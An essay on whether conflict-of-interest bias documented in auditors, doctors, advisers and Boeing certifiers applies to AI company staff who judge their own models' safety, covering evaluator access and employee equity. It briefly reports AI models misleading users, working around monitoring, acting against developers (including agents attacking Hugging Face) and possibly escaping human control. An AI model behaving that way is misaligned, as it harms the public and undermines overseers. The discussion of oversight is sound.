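# Does evidence of bias in paid professionals apply to AI company staff who judge the safety of their own models?

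## The argument from auditors, doctors and advisers to AI company staff

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do much of the safety testing of their own models. Their employees run the tests, interpret the results and advise on release. Many of these employees also hold equity (shares or share options), which gains or loses value with the company. Suppose a manager asks one of them, who intends to answer honestly, whether a new model is safe to release. Saying yes would give the company a product and probably raise the value of her shares, whereas saying no would mean delay and extra work for her colleagues and might let a competitor release first.

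She has a conflict of interest because she owes other people an accurate judgment but gains from one particular verdict. Researchers have long studied auditors, doctors and financial advisers in the same position. Many conclude that it produces bias, a systematic gap between a person's sincere judgment and what an equally informed person with no stake would conclude. Critics of AI companies extend this conclusion to the staff who assess the companies' models. The question has practical importance for those staff because some of them doubt whether their employers should release models they have already built, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

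### What AI company staff judge

Deciding whether a model is safe involves several judgments. A typical example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its abilities and safety tests. Some judgments concern dangerous abilities. Anthropic's staff had to decide whether the model could help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, whether it could stand in for the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new one, and how much it could speed up AI research. Others concern the model's tendencies, such as misleading users or working around monitoring. Staff also judge the strength of the safeguards, for instance whether testers can get past the filters that block dangerous requests.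 Readiness for release depends on all these judgments together, because a dangerous ability may be tolerable if the safeguard against it is strong.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model. Less often, it publishes a risk report, which covers all its models and gives its argument about how much catastrophic risk they pose. Each system card explains what the new model changes in the risk report. According to the April 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and a company official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Outside testers contribute evidence, but Anthropic staff ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

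### The premises and what they need

Laid out in steps, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. When professionals work for someone who wants a particular verdict, their sincere judgments shift towards that verdict.
2. The cause is a general feature of human judgment, and nothing peculiar to accountancy, medicine or finance.
3. AI company staff judge under the same conditions.
4. So their safety verdicts probably lean towards "safe".

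The claim that sincere judgments shift requires evidence of what professionals privately believe. Evidence of what they sign or prescribe is not enough, because people sometimes sign what they doubt. The claim also requires evidence that payment causes the shift, since payers may simply choose professionals who already agree with them. The claim about human judgment in general requires a mechanism that could operate at an AI company as well as in an audit office. The claim that AI staff are subject to the same bias requires them to resemble these professionals in whatever causes the shift, which is harder to establish than that the same label fits both groups. AI staff hold shares whereas auditors earn fees, often believe in a mission, know the technology better than anyone who might check them, sometimes dissent in public, and could themselves be harmed if they are wrong. Any of these differences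 might weaken or strengthen the analogy.

The conclusion is about a tendency and does not show that any given verdict is false, because a judge who leans towards "safe" will still be right about every model that is safe.

### Evidence from the three professions

The auditor studies come closest to what the argument requires. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules offered no clear answer. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into it. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. There was no real client and no fee depended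 on the answer, so being told whom they worked for was enough to change the judgments of experienced auditors.

The gap is modest, though. Both groups rejected the accounting in most cases, and the difference between their own valuations of the disputed items was not statistically significant. On the other hand, these auditors had reason to be on their guard. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

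To measure private beliefs, Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment with 112 paid volunteers who were not auditors. In each group of four, a buyer and a seller negotiated the sale of a company, each with an agent. The agents first openly advised the buyer or seller they represented. Then each wrote a private estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. The experimenters asked the agents to be impartial and paid $3 extra for any estimate within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight professors. The professors valued the company at $14 million, while the private estimates averaged $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents.

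That gap of nearly $8 million between their private estimates was as wide as the gap in their open advice. If the agents had slanted their advice only to please their principals, the two sides' estimates should have converged once they were paid for accuracy and answered in private. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. Some agents may have kept to a figure in private to feel consistent with what they had said in public. The researchers acknowledge this, and reply that working professionals would feel the same pressure.

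The experimenters paid some agents a flat $9, some a share of their principal's gains, and some with the chance of future business. The scheme made no significant difference to the agents' private estimates, which is awkward for the usual version of the argument. Agents on the flat fee had nothing to gain from favouring either side, but they still leaned towards their own. The experiment does not show that pay is harmless, because it had only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, with a few dollars at stake, and could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. It does suggest that Moore and colleagues found a bias that can arise without a financial incentive, from answering to a person whose wishes are known. If so, an AI company employee who sold all her shares could still be biased, because she would still answer to an employer.

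For doctors the numbers are far larger and the inference weaker. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, linked records of drug company payments to the prescriptions of 279,669 US physicians. Almost all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Physicians who had accepted a single meal promoting a drug were likelier to choose it over its rivals, for all four drugs in the study. The odds were 18 per cent higher for rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and more than twice as high for desvenlafaxine, an antidepressant. More meals, and dearer ones, went with higher rates. (Desvenlafaxine was a rare choice to begin with. A doctor who would otherwise pick it for 0.6 per cent of such prescriptions would, at double the odds, pick it for a little over 1 per cent.)

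DeJong and colleagues state that they found an association, not a cause. Companies may take doctors to lunch who already like their products. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* acknowledges the same possibility in its own results. The two explanations are hard to separate in *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin*, a study of 102,590 matched physicians. Physicians who took payments in 2016 had about 58 more insulin claims each in 2017 than those who did not. But their claims had grown by only 2.4 more since 2016, so nearly all of the gap already existed that year. Either the companies were courting heavy prescribers or earlier payments had already increased prescribing.

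Prescribing records also don't show what the doctors believed. The systematic review *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* provides a little evidence on that. It includes a case of physicians who attended a symposium with all expenses paid by the sponsor. Their prescribing of two of the company's drugs roughly tripled afterwards, and they insisted that the trip had made no difference.

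Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that Canadian financial advisers bought the same sort of funds for themselves as they recommended to clients. This complicates the standard complaint that advisers recommend expensive funds because the funds pay them commission. With their own money, the advisers traded often, chased recent winners and preferred costly, actively managed funds, and after fees they did about as badly as their clients. They went on investing this way after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress. In a working version of the paper, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018) give the average yearly cost of the funds as 2.43 per cent in advisers' portfolios and 2.36 per cent in clients'. Both groups fell about 3 percentage points a year short of passive benchmarks.

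The advisers were sincere, but their pay may not have made them so. In the working version of their paper, Linnainmaa and colleagues report no systematic change in how advisers traded from before they joined the industry to after they left. Investors without an adviser make many of the same mistakes, and an equally informed person with no stake might well have held the same beliefs. If so, "bias" is the wrong word. The researchers add that a firm with poor incentives could hire people who will give expensive advice in good faith. They doubt that this explains their own sample, because those advisers were more like franchisees than employees. The possibility is harder to dismiss for an AI company, which chooses its staff and is unlikely to get applications from people who think frontier models are too dangerous to build.

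The studies support a narrower premise than the one critics usually state. Working on someone's behalf can shift a sincere judgment when the evidence is open to interpretation. The additional effect of money is less certain. Where people's beliefs match their financial interests, part of the match may arise because they chose, or were hired for, work that fit what they already believed.

### Why the shift might be general

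Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, propose a mechanism for bias that does not depend on the profession. They argue that self-interest influences judgment automatically, quickly and without effort, in ways people mostly cannot detect by introspection. Professional duty requires deliberate thought, which is slow and easily crowded out when people are busy. The result is motivated reasoning, in which people gather and weigh evidence in ways that favour the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. Drawing on the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, they describe people as asking "Can I believe it?" about a welcome claim and "Must I believe it?" about an unwelcome one.

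An AI company employee could do this with test results by accepting a reassuring score as it stands but sending an alarming one back for a check of the test's design. Each check may be reasonable, but checking only the alarming results slants the overall assessment.

Moore and Loewenstein do not claim that every conflict of interest works this way, or that everyone succumbs. They also note that people think deliberately about unfamiliar tasks but come to do repeated ones by habit. If that is right, staff will probably examine a strange new behaviour in a model more carefully than the fifteenth run of a standard test.

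The same line of research led to a theory of "moral seduction", in which pressures to slant a conclusion build up gradually and most professionals do not notice (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*). They give the example of an auditor who, in the first year, accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes just past the edge, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on his earlier decision. In the third year he endorses accounts that plainly break the rules, hoping that the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth, he and the client are working together to hide what happened in earlier years. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues present this sequence as a hypothesis, not a documented history, of how the audit firm Arthur Andersen came to approve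 the accounts of Enron, the energy company whose collapse destroyed the firm.

Safety verdicts on AI models also build on earlier ones, and staff who called the last model's risk low have some reason to find the next model only a little different. Anthropic ruled out dangerous automation of research by Mythos 5.1 for the same reasons as for the frontier model before it. Moral seduction could explain this, but so could a real similarity between the two models in this respect. Anthropic's staff did make an unwelcome change to their assessment of another risk, that of a model acting against its developers' intentions. In 2026 they raised their rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from such behavior from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests.

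### Biased belief, misreported belief and tolerance for risk

Complaints about AI companies' safety verdicts often fail to distinguish biased belief, misreporting and a high tolerance for risk, the last of which may not be a fault. Suppose a careful outsider with all the employee's evidence would put the chance of serious misuse at 5 per cent. An employee with a biased belief sincerely puts it at 1 per cent. An employee who misreports believes it is 5 per cent but writes 1 per cent. An employee with an accurate belief and a high tolerance for risk believes and reports 5 per cent, but recommends release because she thinks the benefits are worth it. All three approve the model, so a reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell them apart.

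The three cases need different remedies. A promise of anonymity might lead the person who misreports to give the true figure. It would not change the biased employee's answer, which is already an honest 1 per cent, so somebody else would have to redo the estimate. The dispute with the risk-tolerant employee is about who may accept a 5 per cent risk on other people's behalf, not about an error of fact.

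The distinction between misreporting and bias also affects what counts as proof. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues recount that in hearings in 2000, members of the US Securities and Exchange Commission looked for an email or memo that would reveal a knowingly corrupt audit, and the accounting industry pointed out that there was none. If the auditors believed their own opinions, no such message would exist. The absence of incriminating messages inside an AI company would likewise be evidence against misreporting, but it wouldn't show whether staff were biased.

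Published verdicts often don't separate the estimated risk from the risk that staff would tolerate. Readers can't tell from the word "low" alone what probability staff have in mind or at what level they would stop. The choice of baseline makes verdicts even harder to interpret. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk they add, given that other companies have models too. An employee may think the absolute risk is considerable but favour release because the marginal risk is small. A critic who calls this bias has mistaken a disagreement about standards for an error of judgment, although estimates of marginal risk can be biased as easily as any others.

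### Motive, latitude and correction

An auditor's judgment shifts mainly because of three factors, and we can compare the AI company employee with the auditor on each. Motive is how much the judge gains from a particular verdict. Latitude is how much room the evidence leaves for interpretation. Correction is how reliably someone or something catches errors. These factors help sort the considerations but don't combine into a numerical score.

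Moore and colleagues deliberately chose accounting problems without a clear answer, which gave the auditors wide latitude, and no auditor faced a penalty for being wrong. We shouldn't expect an eight-point gap when auditors count the cash in a bank account. The doctors had a tiny motive, a meal, and were choosing among drugs of the same class, where one choice is often about as defensible as another. The advisers had plenty of chances to correct themselves, since they saw poor returns in their own accounts year after year, but they carried on investing the same way.

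Equity can give AI company staff a strong motive to judge their own models safe, and working for the company gives them a motive even without it. Their room for judgment also appears to be wide and growing. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that its assessments of what models can do "increasingly rely on subjective judgments". Its newest model had reached the top of many of the concrete tests, so staff had to rely on noisy trends and colleagues' impressions of the model's strengths and weaknesses (for one model, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its own staff). Outside experts do not always narrow the range of plausible judgments. When Anthropic asked chemistry specialists how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone plan a catastrophic attack, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0 on a scale that runs to 4. Someone who wanted a reassuring answer could choose the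 third rating without making anything up.

Events are a weak check on staff's estimates of the gravest risks. Suppose staff put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and the true figure is 5 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰), compared with about 90 per cent if the staff were right. Ten such years would therefore not expose the error, and would even count slightly in favour of the staff's estimate. In the meantime, the company would have released dozens of models.

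Smaller incidents happen sooner, and Anthropic's revised rating shows that staff can respond to them. Otherwise, correction depends on people examining the reasoning before anything goes wrong. METR (2026), an external evaluator (an organisation outside the company that tests models or reviews its safety claims), examined one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its original review, METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its verdict of very low risk. Such scrutiny is not automatic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of the August 2026 risk report, but Mowshowitz noted on reading the report that the Trust had not done so.

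## Independent gatekeepers compared with in-house staff

Anthropic's trust can decide whether to ask for an outside review, but the law requires a company whose shares trade on a US stock exchange to have an independent auditor examine its accounts every year. The auditor is a gatekeeper, an outside professional whose approval others rely on. Someone who tests models at a frontier AI company is an employee who has a manager and usually has no licence and few settled standards to follow. The findings on auditors apply to model testers only if these differences do not reduce the bias.

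### What an auditor has and an AI employee lacks

An auditor works for a separate firm with many clients, so she can displease one and keep her job. An AI company employee has a single employer, which controls her pay, promotion and job security, so she has a stronger motive to reach the verdict it wants. Companies do pay their own auditors and can replace one they dislike, which narrows the difference. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, an article in a management journal, describes a case in which investors sued the audit firm Coopers & Lybrand. They contended that one of its partners was "hungry for business" after the firm passed him over for extra profit-sharing because he had sold too few of its services. AI safety researchers don't usually face this pressure to win customers.

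Auditors and AI staff both know whose side they are on before they see any evidence, and this apparently changes how people read it. In experiments that the article reviews, volunteers played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road collision and predicted what a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted much higher awards than defendants did, even when the experimenters paid for accuracy. The gap was substantially smaller when volunteers read the case materials before learning their side.

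An auditor also holds a licence that a body independent of the client can revoke. If an AI employee judges badly, usually only her employer can punish her, and her employer wanted the favourable verdict. A licence therefore lets an outside body correct bad judgment and gives the auditor some motive to be strict. It probably does less to reduce sincere error, because a licensing body can discipline an auditor who ignored the rules but will seldom fault one who settled a doubtful case in the client's favour.

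Accounting rules are often flexible, but they limit auditors' discretion by excluding many answers. AI safety staff have much less guidance. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims on the subject are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Two teams could look at the same results and reach opposite verdicts without either breaking a rule. Mistakes are also harder to correct, because a critic must first establish what would count as one. Of all the differences between the two jobs, this lack of standards probably does the most to make bias more likely among AI staff.

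The threat of legal liability gives auditors a reason to be careful. In 1996 a federal jury found Coopers & Lybrand liable to investors on fraud charges after its auditors failed to detect $985 million of overstated earnings at Phar-Mor, a chain of discount stores. If an AI model harmed people, they would be more likely to sue the company than the employee who had judged the model safe. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* questions whether lawsuits do much to reduce bias, since a distant and uncertain penalty does little to prevent errors that people don't notice they are making. But firms that fear lawsuits have a reason to pay for second reviews, which can catch the first reviewer's honest mistakes.

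Moore and colleagues' experiment can't show how much liability reduces bias, because the auditors who volunteered for it couldn't be sued for a wrong answer. In that respect they were more like AI company employees than practicing auditors, so the results may apply more directly to AI staff than to the auditing profession.

Finally, auditors have a duty to third parties. Warren Burger, then Chief Justice of the United States, wrote in 1984 that an auditor owes "ultimate allegiance" to a company's creditors and stockholders and to the investing public. An AI company employee may feel an equally strong duty to the public, but no such ruling covers her job. The duty alone may not change much, since the agents in Moore and colleagues' second experiment leaned towards their own side even though the experimenters had asked them to be impartial. The duty matters more as a basis for lawsuits, which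 are part of correction.

### Whether an openly partial verdict misleads anyone

Even if AI staff are more biased than auditors, they might mislead people less. A biased auditor does harm because readers take her approval for an independent opinion. Anthropic's risk report has Anthropic's name on it, so readers can see that it isn't independent and can discount it as they would a carmaker's praise for its own brakes.

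This works only for readers who have other sources of information. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, to meet the requirements of California's law on frontier AI. Regulators therefore begin with what the company tells them. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), customers choosing a model typically combine the developer's assessments with those of outsiders. The outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest, but they often lack the access needed to assess the risk. A journalist writing on the day of a release may have little information except the system card.

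Readers who do discount the verdict still have to decide by how much. If staff put a risk at 1 per cent, a sceptic has no obvious reason to read that as 2 per cent rather than 10. Some of the most important readers are the company's own leaders, who use the verdict to decide on release. They have the same stake as their staff, or a bigger one, so they are unlikely to discount the verdict as an outsider would.

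### Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the regulator

Some employees of aircraft manufacturers resemble AI safety staff more closely than auditors do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, relies on people at Boeing and other manufacturers to do some of the reviewing (Fortune, 2024). The manufacturer pays these authorised representatives, but they act for the FAA when they check whether a design meets the regulations. An FAA office oversees the arrangement at Boeing. In the years before the 737 Max crashes, Boeing's administrator of the arrangement was also vice president for safety, security and compliance in its airliner division. Nearly all manufacturers follow this practice, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

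In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39 per cent said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to a congressional investigation cited by The New Daily (2020). An earlier report, relayed by Bloomberg, put the share at about one in three respondents and noted that respondents worked on a range of airliners, not just the 737 MAX. More than 80 per cent of respondents also expressed confidence in the procedures for dealing with such pressure.

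The survey is better evidence of a motive to misreport than of bias. People can report only pressure they notice, so a representative whose judgment had shifted without her noticing might truthfully answer that nobody had pressed her. The 39 per cent could therefore include many people who resisted the pressure and leave out those whose judgment had shifted most.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. Its new automatic system, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157 on board. CBS News reported that a failed sensor had set off MCAS in both cases.

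The House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff wrote the investigation's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They blamed wrong technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. One assumption was about how quickly pilots would react if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. Federal guidelines allowed four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to. Business Jet Traveler, which describes this episode, also reports that the committee documented several cases in which authorised representatives failed to pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer.

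Some of this was concealment. According to the committee's chairman, Boeing staff agreed at a 2013 meeting never to talk about MCAS outside the company. If Boeing had presented MCAS as a new system, the FAA might have required simulator training for pilots, which could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on one airline's contract alone. The four-second assumption is a better candidate for motivated reasoning. It came from official guidance and suited the company, so an engineer asking "Can I believe it?" could easily have answered yes. It could also have been an ordinary mistake.

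The case doesn't show that an outside gatekeeper would have done better. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). They did so even though the FAA owned no part of Boeing and had the authority to refuse.

AI company staff have fewer restraints in several respects than Boeing's representatives had. The representatives checked designs against written regulations and had a formal duty to the FAA, which could ground the aircraft. AI staff apply tests that their company has mostly chosen, and no regulator has appointed them. But written rules also have limits. After the crashes, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the committee's staff took as proof that the regulations were inadequate.

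Other differences make Boeing a poor guide to what will happen at AI companies. The committee's staff called the two crashes extraordinary, given how much safer flying had become over the previous two decades. Manufacturers' employees helped certify aircraft throughout that period, so an industry can have a good safety record while insiders help judge safety, at least where investigators study every serious accident. AI companies also publish many of their test results, including unwelcome ones, while Boeing withheld information about the system that failed.

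### How soon a wrong verdict comes to light

The first 737 MAX crash came less than 20 months after the aircraft was certified. Feedback in aviation is unusually clear, because a crash is impossible to overlook and investigators can usually trace its cause. Even so, airlines kept flying the aircraft for more than four months after it, until the second crash. The FAA's formal inquiries into possible pressure on Boeing's representatives came later still, in letters of June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020).

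Auditors can wait longer to learn that they were wrong. Phar-Mor overstated its earnings for three years before it filed for bankruptcy in 1992, and the jury's verdict against its auditors took nearly four more. Bankruptcy exposed the error, but if a company recovers, a similar error may never come to light. Doctors often get no clear feedback on the kind of choice that DeJong and colleagues studied. A patient who does badly on one of two similar drugs might have done just as badly on the other. Only a comparison of many patients can show which drug was better, and even that won't tell a doctor which of her prescriptions were mistakes.

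In AI, how soon a mistaken judgment comes to light depends on what staff concluded. When they conclude that a model's filters will block dangerous requests, people outside the company can start trying to get past the filters on the day of release. Errors about a model's behaviour inside the company can also surface quickly, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers could not have caught that problem with their usual access. Until recently they often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release, and the problem arose much earlier in development.

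Quick feedback on smaller matters can't make up for the lack of feedback on the most serious risks. A team that has often been right about filters has learned little about whether a more capable model would try to escape human control. Its good record could even make it too confident about that question, which it has had no practice judging.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

If events can't correct these verdicts in time, other people have to. Brundage and colleagues see two weaknesses in self-assessment. First, developers can't foresee every risk of their own systems, and a close-knit team may stop voicing doubts. Second, a company racing to release a model also decides whether the model is too dangerous to release, and it may press its safety teams to narrow their tests or approve the model early. Only the second weakness is a conflict of interest. Because of the first, even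 a company with nothing to gain from a favourable verdict would benefit from outside review.

They propose that independent auditors with deep access to confidential information check companies' safety claims and evaluate their practices. They distinguish four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but its staff could still be sincerely biased. Their proposal that auditors choose their own measures, as well as validating the company's, is more useful against bias because the auditors then redo the judgment themselves.

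The paper also recommends accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them, like the one that oversees US accounting firms. Some of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that evaluate AI companies and would gain influence if companies took the advice. Their interest doesn't refute the argument, but outside evaluators have motives too.

Outside evaluators' access has widened since the paper appeared in January 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of them "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Six AI companies then signed an accord at the White House that included independent audits, though Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it created no legally binding rules.

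Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. In October it announced that METR staff were working with such access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that there were six of them and that the company could not veto their conclusions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, a rule that auditors already follow with their clients. By then METR had spent two months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

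In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, leaving both METR's and Anthropic's staff very uncertain. Using evaluators without shares in Anthropic reduced the motive for a favourable verdict, but the evidence still left room for judgment. Cotra argues that readers should be able to examine the evidence and not have to trust an evaluator's judgment on hard questions, but the redactions largely prevented this.

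Some critics doubt that METR is independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that many of its staff would fail the independence test that accountants must pass. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Gyges adds that free use of the models is worth a great deal of money and that Anthropic can withdraw access at any time. But METR has publicly rejected the reasoning in part of an Anthropic risk report and told readers about the redactions. It therefore probably doesn't approve whatever it sees, though it could still favour the company slightly in close cases. Placing evaluators in the company's offices could increase any such bias, because they would get to know the people whom a harsh verdict would hurt.

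OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November it named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce takes no payment and controls what its report concludes, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give an unredacted version of the report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says the arrangement isn't comparable to employee-like access.

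Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors have access to the company's internal messages. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These rules restrict the casual conversations in which an employee might mention a doubt that isn't in the system card.

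OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits may prevent Apollo from definitively determining whether OpenAI's models could act against their users.

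## Company shares compared with fees

Anthropic wants outside evaluators to hold no equity in the company, but its own staff hold a great deal. Their shares are worth far more than any of the sums in the studies of auditors, doctors and advisers. Shares also tie income to a safety verdict differently from a fee or a salary, and staff who hold them do not always gain by approving a model.

An auditor on a fixed fee and an employee on a salary both get this year's pay whatever they conclude. They can lose next year's work or a promotion over an unwelcome verdict, but only if somebody notices it and chooses to punish them.

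An employee who owns company shares can lose money because of her safety verdict without anyone deciding to penalize her. If her warning delays a product and the share price falls as a result, she loses money even if her manager thanks her for the warning. But she also loses money if she approves a model that later does serious damage and the share price falls. Her shares therefore give her a financial interest in the consequences of her verdict. An auditor on a fixed fee has such an interest only through the threat of lawsuits or a lost reputation.

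### What US rules forbid auditors

Under US Securities and Exchange Commission rules (SEC, 2021), someone working on an audit is not independent if she or anyone in her immediate family has a direct investment of any size in the client, including shares and options. An auditor who inherits a client's shares has 30 days to get rid of them. Even a credit card balance that stays above $10,000 breaks the rules if the client is the lender. *Qualifications of Accountants* (Federal Register, 2020) changed the treatment of some loans and business relationships but kept the ban on direct investments.

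The SEC also forbids contingent fees, which depend on what the auditor finds or on the result of her work. Law Journal Newsletters (2005) reported that the board that oversees US audit firms has a similar rule. In the SEC's letter to Bruce P. Webb (2004), chair of the accounting profession's ethics committee, the SEC's chief accountant gave the example of a firm that advises a client on tax and takes 30 per cent of whatever the client saves. The firm and the client then both gain from a larger saving. The tax authority might later challenge the saving and shrink the fee, but the chief accountant thought this risk "heightens, not lessens, the mutuality of interest" between the two. He also said that an unwritten understanding, or "a wink and a nod", would not get them round the rule.

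A share is much like that percentage fee, since its owner gains and loses with the company. AI company staff who hold shares would fail the SEC's tests for auditor independence on several grounds. They have a direct investment in the company, they work for it, and some of them test models they helped build, which is like an auditor checking her own work.

Comparing AI company staff with auditors is a little unfair, because the rules against holding shares apply to outsiders. A company's own accountants may hold its shares because an independent auditor will check their figures afterwards. AI company staff are like those accountants, except that their companies aren't required to have someone without shares check their safety judgments.

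The rules are also weak evidence of how much owning shares shifts anyone's judgment. The SEC wants auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance", so it has reason to ban holdings that would worry investors even if those holdings never influenced an audit.

### How much AI company staff own

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company sold them to investors at $83 each. At that price, its 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026).

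Figures from the prospectus roughly support the total. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports these figures, which show that employees held around 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. An option was therefore worth about $80 at the offer price. The options come to roughly $144 billion and the other awards to $91 billion, for a total of $235 billion before tax. The $240 billion in The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* is higher partly because it does not subtract what staff must pay to use their options.

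The headline of Fore (2026), *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, gave a much larger figure for the staff's gain, $430 billion. The options and awards in the prospectus would be worth that much only at a share price of nearly $150, but the shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17. The headline figure measures something different from the value of those options and awards, and may include the founders' shares or shares that staff already owned outright.

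The mean of $44 million is also a poor guide to what a typical employee holds. Cameron cites estimates by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 of them more than $100 million. If that is right, the median employee had about $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean, while the top 600 together held at least $60 billion. Fore's article on the offering gives a lower figure of at least 400 people above $100 million. The Jerusalem Post reports that staff hired in the past two years hold $10 million to $35 million each, which is hard to reconcile with Hill.com's estimate that nearly half the workforce held less than $10 million. These are all outsiders' estimates, and none gives separate figures for the people who judge safety. A tester who joined this year may own a small fraction of what her most senior colleagues own. If holdings affect judgment, the effect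 may be greatest among the senior staff who make the final decision on release.

Staff can't turn most of this wealth into cash yet. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35 per cent becomes eligible after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the wider schedule releases shares in batches from 15 December and over the following year. A pool that also included directors, former staff and consultants could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, but the number they sold isn't public.

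The share price moves a lot. It fell from $97.17 to $88.30 on the second day of trading, which cost the average employee nearly $5 million on paper. Swings of that size would hide the effect of most safety verdicts, so an employee will rarely see how much a particular delay cost her. This may weaken the financial motive in everyday work.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of the business, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. An employee who held shares and concluded that this work was too dangerous to continue would be putting much of the company's value in doubt, along with much of her own wealth.

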